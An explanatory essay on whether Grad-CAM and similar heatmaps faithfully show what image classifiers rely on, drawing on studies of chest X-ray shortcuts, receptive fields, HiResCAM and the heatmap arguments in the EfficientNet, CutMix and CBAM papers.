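The heatmap also made the token look more important than it was. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells each identified the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Zech and colleagues had to subtract the map's average value to make the strongest regions stand out. They had also subtracted the other two hospitals' maps from the NIH map. Unlike the difference between two maps, the result changes if the same pattern is added to all three, so part of what it shows could be irrelevant to the network's probabilities.

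The maps also did not reveal every clue. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without error. Zech and colleagues later found, by looking through the images, that the emergency department images were stored with inverted colours.

The best evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital an image came from as a cue is an experiment without heatmaps. Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

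### Heatmaps against experts' outlines

Heatmaps meant for doctors can be checked against the regions a radiologist would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, it still overlapped the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second set did, though its overlap was greater on two findings. Its brightest point also fell inside the reference outline less often than the point the radiologists chose.

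The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969. But Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists.

Poor overlap between the heatmaps and the relevant regions doesn't establish that the networks used the wrong parts of the images. Saporta and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment in which a network may or may not use the relevant region, and a heatmap method may or may not show what the network uses. Overlap can be poor because the network uses the right region but the method fails to show it, or because the network uses the wrong region, whether or not the method shows that. Overlap alone can't distinguish these cases. In this study the method is a plausible cause, because Saporta and colleagues enlarged 14×14 maps to images about 2,000 pixels across. Each cell then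 covers some 140 pixels across, which is far too coarse to outline a thin tube. Overlap was worse for small and elongated findings.

A low score can also result from a bad network. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube used to treat them, so a network may learn to detect the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and could score poorly against an outline of the collapsed lung.

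High overlap is also ambiguous, because some findings appear in a predictable place. An enlarged heart is in much the same place on most chest X-rays, so a map that always highlighted that place would overlap highly regardless of what the network used to classify the image.

*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a workshop paper by Somani and Prasad (2025), draws the same distinction for photographs. It concerns segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Because outlines take a lot of work to draw, engineers often train a classifier on class labels and use its heatmaps as rough outlines for training a second network. If the classifier recognises boats by the water, the second network may learn to label water as "boat". A heatmap can also cover too little of the object, as when it highlights only a bird's belly. Such a map may be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still make a poor outline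 of the bird.

One study compared the regions highlighted by nine explanation methods for one ResNet-50 with the true outlines of objects. Grad-CAM's average overlap was 0.70 for birds and for everyday objects, and 0.55 for underwater scenes. Its maps reportedly covered only 50–60% of the everyday objects. The two figures for everyday objects are hard to reconcile, since overlap can't exceed coverage if both use the same outline and the same cut-off for what counts as highlighted. The coverage figure used outlines from another program, SAM2, which may explain the difference. Either way, the maps missed a substantial part of many objects.

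The methods also disagreed with each other. On everyday objects, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME, which perturbs patches of the image and measures the effect on the output, was often below 0.4. Two maps that overlap so little can't both be a complete account of what the score depends on. Comparing them with outlines doesn't show which is more accurate, because the outlines contain no information about the network.

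Somani and Prasad also found maps that highlighted perches and foliage instead of birds, and suggested that the classifier may use them. This interpretation assumes that the map is faithful. Covering the perch and checking whether the score falls would directly test whether the classifier uses it.

### Moving the heat onto the tumour

Training can make a network's heatmaps overlap more with the relevant object. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined whether such maps also become more faithful. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each scan showing one of three types of tumour, with outlines drawn by radiologists. They trained two ResNet-50 networks to identify the tumour type, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra term in the training loss. They did this five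 times, each time testing on a different fifth of the patients.

The extra term rewards maps that move with the image. If you flip a scan, its Grad-CAM map should flip too. For scan $x_i$ with random crop or flip $T_i$, and with $g$ for the Grad-CAM map, the term is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

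Here "sim" is the cosine similarity between two maps, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The numerator compares the transformed map of a scan with the map of the transformed scan, and the denominator includes the maps of the other scans in the batch. The term doesn't use the tumour outlines, and it is small when a scan's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans.

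| Measure | Ordinary training | With extra term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of heat inside tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion score | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion score | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region-removal score | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The first two rows measure localisation, and both improved clearly. They only compare a map with an outline, so they don't measure how the network's output responds when the tumour changes. The other three rows measure the network's output as pixels in the scan are restored or removed in order of their heat. One of these improved by 0.05, one worsened by 0.05 and one stayed the same. Both changes were smaller than the variation between the five rounds, so Akter and colleagues count the result as a gain in localisation only.

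The dataset gives another reason not to assume that a network relies on the tumour when the heat falls there. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours in these scans with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They think the clue is which brain slices the radiologists selected. For pituitary tumours, both of Akter and colleagues' networks were right more than 94% of the time, yet less than 6% of the heat was inside the tumour. This is consistent with the networks using something other than the tumour, but it doesn't prove that they did.

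The study doesn't show that faithfulness stayed the same. It covers one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. It also tested each map on that map's own network, so the scores partly reflect how quickly the network's output drops as pixels are removed, regardless of order.

The extra term could also improve the maps without changing what the network relies on. It acts directly on the predicted class's map, so it could push the network to add the same pattern to all three classes' maps. This would move some of the heat onto the tumour without affecting the probabilities. Any shared pattern cancels in the differences between the classes' maps, so measuring localisation on those differences would show how much of the gain remains.

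## Can a map highlight parts of the image that the classifier did not use?

A map can highlight parts of the image that the classifier did not use, for two reasons. First, Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, even when later layers use the channel in one corner and not in another. This affects only some networks, and EfficientNet is not among them. Second, a cell of the map grid can respond to pixels far from the square that the heatmap colours for it. This affects almost every convolutional network, including EfficientNet.

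### One weight for a whole channel

EfficientNet averages each feature map before the final layer. Some other networks skip this step and have a separate final weight for every cell of every channel:

$$S_c=\sum_k\sum_{x,y}w_k^c(x,y)\,f_k(x,y).$$

(The layer may also add a constant for each class.) Such a network can treat the same pattern differently depending on where it appears. A patch of blue might count towards "aeroplane" at the top of a photograph but not at the bottom.

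Take one channel on a 2×2 grid:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Final weight | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Contribution to the score | 12 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The score is 12 − 4 = 8. The gradient at each cell equals the cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get (3 + 0 − 1 + 2)/4 = 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by 1. The heatmap has three equally strong spots, although only the top left cell raised the score. The top right cell had no effect, and the bottom left cell lowered the score.

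Draelos and Carin describe the general problem. Whatever the gradients are, each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as the feature map, or the same pattern with its signs reversed. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$H_c(x,y)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\,f_k(x,y).$$

In the example, this gives the third row of the table. If a single linear layer follows the last feature maps, the gradient always equals the weight, so each value of $H_c$ is exactly what that cell adds to the score. The values sum to the class score, apart from the constant. For these networks, HiResCAM is therefore guaranteed to highlight every cell that raises the score, and no others.

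The guarantee does not extend to networks with several layers after the feature maps, because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Suppose the later layers turn one cell's activation $f$ into the score $S=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-f)$. The score rises until $f$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $f=4$ the gradient is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell blank, even though setting the activation to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

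To see how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin took versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cells' true contributions for every class in both networks. (HiResCAM's error was zero, but this follows from the formula and isn't an experimental finding.)

They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who did not know which method had produced which map. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers said Grad-CAM was more focused on the sofa and 13% said HiResCAM was. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines. For the ResNet, the overlap was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps therefore looked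 more convincing, although they were less faithful to what the classifier used. In chest scans, Grad-CAM could instead highlight areas outside the relevant organ. For two lung abnormalities, it highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM applied to the same network highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the averaging problem with a network that has no access to part of the image. They started from VGG16, a 2014 network that passes its last feature maps to three fully connected layers. They removed the last max-pooling layer, which left a 14×14 grid with 256 channels. They then fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the next layer.

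The five remaining rows of cells line up with the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

The masked network, trained on ImageNet, classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think accuracy fell only slightly because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

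They tested the maps on two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class. The joins are obvious, so they made a second set with an image generator, asking it for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. They cropped these pictures so that one animal was mostly in the unseen zone.

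Using the same kind of animal twice makes the test hard for Grad-CAM. If a channel responds to fur, for example, it will be active on both animals. The gradients are zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, but if those in the top five rows have a positive average, the channel still gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM applies this weight to the whole channel, including the fur on the animal in the part of the image that the network cannot use.

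Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the error by dividing the norm of the map in the unseen zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map.

| Method | How it weights a channel | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | Score when the channel masks the image | 19.9% | 18.5% |
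| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the channel | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradient averaged by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Higher-order derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that raise the score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of variation, ignoring the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method that uses one weight per channel highlighted part of the unseen zone, so these methods can highlight pixels that don't influence the output.

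The percentages are shares of the norm, not of the heat, so they are easy to misread. A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%. A map about 40% as strong in the unseen zone as elsewhere would score 22%, as Grad-CAM did. Eigen-CAM did no better than an even map, which is unsurprising because it ignores everything after the feature maps, including the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not report the same measure for the network without the mask, so it is unclear how much the blocked weights reduced the heat at the bottom.

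HiResCAM's 0% was also certain in advance, since the gradients in the bottom nine rows of cells are always zero. Because of those zeros, its maps were blank from pixel row 89 down when enlarged to the size of the image. That is 61% of the image, although the network saw all but the bottom 24%. The network could use an animal between rows 89 and 170, but HiResCAM could never highlight it there, and any heat the animal caused would appear higher up. The maps correctly show which cells the network used, but the software places those cells over the wrong pixels.

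Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed a simpler network with one convolution, a max-pooling step and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. They proved that, with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell has a positive lower bound, even in the unused half. The bound is proportional to the norm of the pixel values in the cell's receptive field, so the map can highlight any part of the image that isn't black.

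The average in the theorem is positive because Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero. Before that step, the random value at each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. The theorem therefore describes the noise in an untrained network's map. The experiment with the trained network is much stronger evidence that a map can highlight parts of the image the classifier did not use.

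### Why averaging is harmless in EfficientNet

The masked network gives different weights to different cells of a channel, which a network with global average pooling, such as EfficientNet or ResNet, cannot do. With this pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. This is true even if several layers follow the pooling, because they receive only the channel averages.

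*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compares explanation methods on ImageNet by measuring how well each method's maps overlapped with marked objects and how much removing the highlighted pixels reduced the network's performance. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored the same on five of the six measures and differed by 0.0001 on the sixth.

Zhang and Günther tested face recognition networks that flatten the feature maps instead of pooling them, and so keep the position of each cell. They removed the most highlighted pixels from one photograph in each pair and recorded how often the network still judged correctly whether the two photographs showed the same person. A better map should make accuracy fall faster. When the network compared frontal and profile views, accuracy averaged 74.9% over the course of the removal with Grad-CAM and 59.3% with a cell-by-cell version. The cell-by-cell version did better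 in all eight tests of the deepest network.

The averaging criticism therefore doesn't apply to maps from EfficientNet's last layer. It would apply to a Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer, where the gradients can differ from cell to cell.

### The pixels behind a cell

In EfficientNet, the map correctly gives each cell's contribution to the score, but a cell's value may come from pixels elsewhere in the image. Suppose an image is a strip of three patches, and each cell takes half the signal from its own patch and a quarter of the signal from each neighbouring patch. If the middle patch has a signal of 8 and the others are empty, the cells have values of 2, 4 and 2. With a final weight of 1 and pooling that sums the cells, the score is 8, and the map assigns a quarter of it to the left cell. Painting over the left patch would not change the score, though, because the entire score comes from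 the signal in the middle patch.

How serious this is depends more on the cell's effective receptive field than on its full, or theoretical, receptive field. The effective receptive field is the smaller region that has an appreciable effect on the cell. Researchers find it by measuring the gradient of the cell's activation with respect to each pixel and averaging the results over many photographs.

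Luo and colleagues derived their square-root rule for its width by tracing influence backwards from a cell to the pixels. In the simplest network, all weights are equal, the stride is 1 and each filter is $k$ cells wide. At each layer, the influence spreads evenly over $k$ positions, like the probabilities in a random walk where each step is equally likely to end at any of them. The variances of the steps add up, so after $n$ layers the influence has a standard deviation of

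$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With filters of width 3, 12 layers give a $\sigma$ of 2.8 pixels and a theoretical field 25 pixels wide. Quadrupling the number of layers to 48 only doubles $\sigma$, to 5.7 pixels, while the theoretical field grows to 97. The effective field in real networks can be larger or smaller than this, because shrinking the grid between layers enlarges it, and the skip connections in ResNets, which let a signal bypass some layers, reduce it.

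Measurements of trained networks don't show the growth with depth that this formula predicts. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* used photographs of birds to measure how strongly pixels influenced the central cell of the 7×7 grid in several ResNets, and fitted a bell curve to the results.

| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Effective $\sigma$ (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 75 |
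| ResNet-34 | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60 |

The theoretical widths differ from those in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* because of differences in implementation details. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples, but the effective field doesn't grow. ResNet-34 has the widest effective field of the five.

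A $\sigma$ of 60 pixels is still large compared with a cell's square of 32×32 pixels. If the bell curve is accurate, only about 5% of the influence on the central cell comes from the pixels directly beneath it. The block of 3×3 cells centered on that cell accounts for about 38% in total, and the remaining 62% comes from further away.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they measure a cell's sensitivity to small changes, averaged over cells, channels and photographs. When a cell responds strongly to a bird's head, most of the response may come from the head. Class activation maps locate objects fairly well on ImageNet, which would be hard to explain if strong activations had little to do with the nearby part of the image. But the figures show that the edges of a red patch are a poor guide to which pixels mattered.

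*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports similar results for larger images (1,024×1,024 pixels). In ResNet-101, a central square of 103×103 pixels accounts for 20% of the influence, and a square about 495 pixels wide accounts for 99%. In ResNet-152, the 99% square is about 600 pixels wide. Both 99% squares are much wider than an ordinary 224-pixel photograph. ResNet-152's extra layers widened the faint outer region but barely changed the centre, with the 20% square growing from 1.0% of the image to 1.1%.

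Taking the map from an earlier layer, where each cell covers a smaller square, is not an obvious improvement. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) found that the effective field in ResNet-50 grows from stage to stage at close to the same rate as the distance between neighbouring cells. An earlier layer therefore gives a finer map with smaller fields, but each field still extends about as many cells beyond its own square. Using an earlier layer also brings back the averaging problem.

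### Signals from the whole image

In EfficientNet, distant pixels can also affect a cell through the squeeze-and-excitation modules in its blocks, and the bell curve doesn't describe this effect. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) designed these modules in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* to give every layer information about the whole image.

The "squeeze" step applies global average pooling to each channel. The "excitation" step passes the resulting list of averages through two small linear layers with a ReLU between them. A sigmoid function then turns each result into a number $s_k$ between 0 and 1, called a gate. Finally, the module multiplies every cell of channel $k$ by $s_k$:

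$$\tilde f_k(x,y)=s_k\,f_k(x,y).$$

Each gate depends on the averages of all the channels, so a change anywhere in the image can alter every cell. *Affine Self Convolution* (2019) therefore describes the module as maximizing the receptive field.

Suppose a fur channel has a value of 4 in a cell over a husky, and its gate is 0.9 when there is snow in the photograph and 0.6 when there isn't. With snow, the cell's value after the module is 3.6. Painting over the snow, even if it is in a far corner, lowers that value to 2.4. The class score drops because the snow is gone, but the map drawn from the original photograph highlights the dog and may not highlight the snow at all. Examining the cells more closely wouldn't reveal the snow's effect, because the cell over the dog does contribute that much to the score.

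The gate multiplies every cell of a channel by the same number, so the pattern within that channel stays the same. The gate can still change the pattern of the combined map, because it changes how much the channel contributes relative to the others.

Hu and colleagues tested whether networks benefit from this whole-image information. Adding the modules to ResNet-50 reduced its ImageNet error from 23.30% to 22.28%. They also tried a version with the same number of added parameters but without the averaging step, so that each gate depended only on the activations at its own cell. Its error was 22.93%, so the averaging accounts for about 0.65 of the 1.02 percentage points gained. This is good evidence that the network used information from the whole image, though the experiment didn't measure how much of a typical cell's value depends on it.

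"Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks" also compares the gates for photographs of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The gates were nearly the same for all four classes in early layers and differed more in later ones. In the last stage, however, most gates in one module were close to 1, so the module did almost nothing, and the final module behaved similarly for all classes. Most of the whole-image adjustment in this network therefore happened before the last stage. A map from the last layer would still include the effects of that adjustment, because the later feature maps are built from the adjusted ones. These measurements come from a modified ResNet-50, and EfficientNet's gates may behave differently.

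### Tracing individual cells

Average measurements can't show which pixels drive a particular cell in a particular photograph. Zhang and Günther tried to find this out with a method called Feature Activation Map Explanation, or FAME, published in May 2026. They change a photograph $I$ step by step to push the activations of one cell towards zero:

$$I\leftarrow I-\eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|},\qquad \nabla=\frac{\partial}{\partial I}\sum_k|f_k(x,y)|.$$

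The step size $\eta$ is 1/255, so the most affected pixel changes by one brightness level per step. After 500 steps, the researchers compare the altered photograph with the original and take the pixels that changed most to be the ones that influence the cell's value most. They blur the differences slightly, rescale them to a maximum of 1 and repeat the procedure for every cell.

When ResNet-101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small area, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large parts of the body and background. The area a cell depended on was often much larger than the square beneath it.

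Zhang and Günther then compared face recognition networks of three depths, using a face in profile. In the shallowest, IResNet34, cells in the top row mostly responded to the part of the image beneath them. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells in the same row responded to the centre of the face. They concluded that deeper networks have larger and shifted receptive fields, and that enlarging a coarse map to the size of the image is therefore unreliable.

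The examples do support the narrower claim that a cell can depend heavily on pixels outside its own square, since one clear case is enough to refute the assumption that it never does. The claim about depth needs more than example pictures, but they are the only evidence here. There is no measure of how far the influence spreads or shifts, and no average over a set of photographs, so a reader can't tell how typical the bear and the face are.

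The procedure itself may also exaggerate the spread. Zhang and Günther found that using more than 300 steps mainly added background to their maps, yet their standard setting was 500. FAME is also designed to silence all of a cell's channels, including any that have little weight for the class, so some of the background it highlights may affect the cell without affecting the class score much.

Another experiment by Zhang and Günther gives better quantitative evidence that working directly with pixels finds influential regions that Grad-CAM misses. They used FAME to lower a class score instead of a cell's activations, on five ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 classes. Removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked highest scored 0.43 on their measure of lost performance, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM. FAME's lead was smaller when they removed 30% (1.15 to 1.04), and Grad-CAM was slightly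 ahead at 50% (2.26 to 2.17). FAME may have done better among the top pixels because Grad-CAM puts its heat in slightly the wrong places, or because FAME's maps are much finer than a 7×7 grid. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The FAME pictures seem to conflict with the ResNet measurements on the effect of depth. In the ResNets, the effective field stayed at about 60 pixels from 50 layers to 152. Both results could be right, because the ResNet measurements cover only the central cell, while the clearest shift in the face networks was in the top row.

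We should expect some inward shift near the edge even in a network with no learned preference for the centre, because part of the bell curve falls outside the picture. In a 224-pixel photograph, the centre of a top-row cell's square is 16 pixels from the upper edge. If the cell's influence follows a bell curve with a $\sigma$ of 60 pixels, cutting off the part above the edge moves the average position of the remaining influence to about 54 pixels from the top, which is in the second row of cells. The map would therefore draw the top-row heat too high, by an amount that depends on the width of the effective field rather than on depth as such.

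## How are maps used to argue that one scaling or training method is better?

Zhang and Günther's claim that deeper networks have shifted receptive fields was based on a few example images. Researchers often use heatmaps similarly to argue that one network is better than another because it relies on the right parts of the image. The EfficientNet paper has a clear example.

### The EfficientNet figure

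Tan and Le enlarged B0 in four ways that cost about the same amount of computation.

| Model | Operations per image (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 | 77.3% |
| Depth ×4 | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| Width ×2 | 1.8 | 78.9% |
| Resolution ×2 | 1.9 | 79.1% |
| Compound (depth ×1.4, width ×1.2, resolution ×1.3) | 1.8 | 81.1% |

The compound model amounts to two steps of the compound rule. To explain why this model did better, the paper shows class activation maps from all five models side by side for two photographs, a bakeshop and a maze, picked at random from the ImageNet validation set. According to the paper, the compound model tends to "focus on more relevant regions with more object details", while the other models lack detail or miss some of the objects.

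Tan and Le leave out details a reader would need to interpret the maps. They don't say whether each map is for the photograph's correct class or the class the model predicted, whether they rescaled each map to its own maximum, or whether the models classified the two photographs correctly. They also don't say how many times they trained each model, so each map may come from a single run. They give no measurement of relevance or detail, so the comparison is by eye.

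### What the argument needs

Tan and Le spend only a few sentences on the figure and don't spell out an argument. For the maps to help explain the accuracy, though, something like the following has to be true:

1. Each map shows which parts of the photograph the model relies on.
2. The maps differ because the models learned different things.
3. The compound model's maps cover more relevant regions, and more object detail, than the other models' maps.
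4. Relying on those regions is part of the reason the compound model is more accurate.

The claim about reliance is partly true for EfficientNet. The map splits the class score exactly among the cells, but the pixels that matter may lie well outside the highlighted square, and some of the heat may be common to all classes. The claim about learning is doubtful because the models also differ in size and input resolution, and either difference alone can change a map.

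A "relevant" region could be one that contains the object or one that helps to distinguish the correct class from the others. The two meanings can differ in an image of a bakeshop, where one tray of pastries might be enough to identify the scene. A map that covers every tray captures more of the objects, but they may not all be necessary for classifying the image.

Two photographs are also very few. Suppose the four enlarged models had equally good maps on average, and a judge who didn't know which model produced which map picked the best map for each photograph. The compound model would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning both times. Two wins would therefore be weak evidence even with a blind judge, and Tan and Le don't mention using one.

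The last step is the hardest to support, because even if the compound model did rely on more of each object, this might contribute little to its accuracy. A more accurate classifier can be worse at locating objects, as Zhou and colleagues found with two versions of GoogLeNet.

### What the accuracy results establish without the maps

The compound model's lead of 2.0 points over the best alternative corresponds to about 1,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs. This is too large to be a fluke of which photographs were in the test. With accuracies near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about

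$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{50{,}000}}\approx0.25\text{ points},$$

provided their mistakes don't tend to fall on different photographs.

Luck in training is also an unlikely explanation. Dollár and colleagues trained each EfficientNet from B0 to B5 three times and reported spreads of only 0.04 to 0.18 points around the average.

A better objection is that the training settings may have suited the compound model. As the EfficientNets grew, Tan and Le increased dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network. They don't say what they did for the models enlarged in only one dimension. Such choices can produce a gap of more than 2 points. Bello and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-200 from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training method. But compound scaling also won when Dollár and colleagues repeated the comparison with one training setup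 for all models.

Compound scaling also beat single-dimension scaling on networks other than B0 and ResNet-50, though by less than on B0. Its lead over the best single-dimension method was 1.4 points on MobileNetV1, an older network for phones, and 0.6 points on its successor, MobileNetV2.

The table seems to combine a newer figure for the baseline, B0, with an older one for the compound model. Dollár and colleagues list two sets of published results for EfficientNet, an original set and a later, improved one. B0 went from 76.3% to 77.3%, and B3, which uses as much computation as the compound model in the table, went from 81.1% to 81.7%. Mixing the two sets would understate the gain from scaling, but it wouldn't affect the comparison among the four enlarged models if their figures all come from the original set.

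So the accuracy results are good evidence that enlarging all three dimensions works better than enlarging one. They don't show why.

### Does compound scaling work by adding detail?

Tan and Le's explanation is that larger images contain finer patterns, which a deeper and wider network can use. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain doesn't require much larger images.

The width-heavy rule that Dollár and colleagues tested puts 80% of the extra computation into width and 10% each into depth and resolution. If computation grows tenfold, the rule multiplies width by $10^{0.4}\approx2.5$, depth by $10^{0.1}\approx1.26$ and resolution by $10^{0.05}\approx1.12$. Enlarging B0 this way gave 82.3% accuracy with 4.1 billion operations. Enlarging it by the original compound rule, which produces B4, gave 82.6% with 4.4 billion. Each pass through the training data took 19.2 minutes for B4 and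 11.1 minutes for the width-heavy model.

Bello and colleagues similarly found that ResNets gained less from larger images beyond 320×320 pixels. One of their ResNets matched EfficientNet-B6's accuracy of 84.0% with images 256 pixels wide instead of 528, or less than a quarter as many pixels. However, it used 1.8 times as many operations, so it may have made up for the missing detail in other ways. These results make it less likely that detail is the main reason compound scaling beats the alternatives, though detail may still help.

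Other work has questioned whether the proportions Tan and Le found around B0 should be used for much larger networks. Bello and colleagues warn that rules found on small models can fail on large ones. They also note that B0 came from a search at one fixed image size, which may not have been the best size for it. *ScaleNet* (2022) adds that a good small network isn't necessarily the best one to enlarge, and that the best proportions may change from one scaling step to the next.

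Researchers can also choose a network without a scaling rule. Dollár and colleagues trained 32 randomly chosen networks of one family at a medium size and kept the best one. It was 0.6 points more accurate than a small network of the same family enlarged to that size, though in a second family the difference was only 0.1 points.

None of this work reproduces the maps in the figure, so it doesn't settle what they mean. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to redraw the figure with the same five kinds of model. The closest is a personal notebook, *CAM visualization of EfficientNet*, which uses Grad-CAM to compare ready-made EfficientNets with ResNet and DenseNet. Those networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scaling.

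### CutMix: a hypothesis from maps, then a measurement

Comparisons like this go back further than EfficientNet, and some came with better evidence. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, proposed a way of altering training images. It cuts a rectangle from one photograph and pastes it into another, then mixes the labels in proportion to area:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

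The mask $M$ is 1 where the first photograph remains and 0 where the second replaces it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first photograph's area that remains. If a patch from a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat.

The CutMix paper compares its method with two earlier ones, Mixup, which blends two whole photographs, and Cutout, which blanks out a square. One figure shows a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle combined or altered by each method, with class activation maps for both breeds. The maps for CutMix highlighted the two dogs accurately, while those for Mixup looked muddled.

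All the maps in the figure came from one ordinary ResNet-50 that had not trained with CutMix. They show how that network responds to altered photographs, so they can't show what a network learns from training on such photographs. Yet Yun and colleagues present the figure as a check that CutMix learns to recognise two objects from partial views.

The figure was more useful for forming a hypothesis. Yun and colleagues guessed that the confusion would make networks trained with Mixup worse at locating objects, then trained networks with each method to test this. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with localisation measured on ImageNet and on a set of bird photographs.

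| Training method | Classification, ImageNet | Localisation, ImageNet | Localisation, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 47.3% | 54.8% |

Mixup did lower localisation here, but only slightly. With VGG, it lowered localisation on ImageNet by 0.2 points but raised it on birds from 37.1% to 41.7%, which contradicts the hypothesis. A test that doesn't use maps supported the hypothesis more. When Yun and colleagues started a Faster R-CNN object detector from the trained networks, Mixup lowered the detector's score from 75.6 to 73.9 and CutMix raised it to 76.7. With a second detector, Mixup made almost no difference.

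CutMix improved localisation in every comparison, most clearly on birds. The ImageNet gain of about 1 point is harder to interpret, because better classification alone could produce it if a success requires the right class as well as a good box, as in the standard ImageNet task.

In the Mixup row, Mixup made the network more accurate without making its maps better at locating objects, so a gain in accuracy, including EfficientNet's, doesn't have to come from better coverage of the object.

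Later summaries can omit these distinctions. *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022), a survey of training methods, reports that heatmaps for CutMix highlight the object more accurately, but doesn't mention that one of the two map figures in the original paper came from a network trained without CutMix.

### CBAM: sixteen photographs and a user study

In *CBAM*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) used maps to explain an improvement in network design. Their module extends squeeze-and-excitation by also multiplying each location in the grid by a number, which can strengthen some locations and weaken others. Adding the module to ResNet-50 cut the ImageNet error from 24.56% to 22.66%, compared with 23.14% for squeeze-and-excitation alone.

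"CBAM: Convolutional Block Attention Module" compares Grad-CAM maps from three networks and judges that the maps from the CBAM network cover the target objects better. It conjectures that the gain in accuracy came from "accurate attention" and from suppressing irrelevant clutter. However, the module directly changes the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses to compute its maps, which complicates the comparison.

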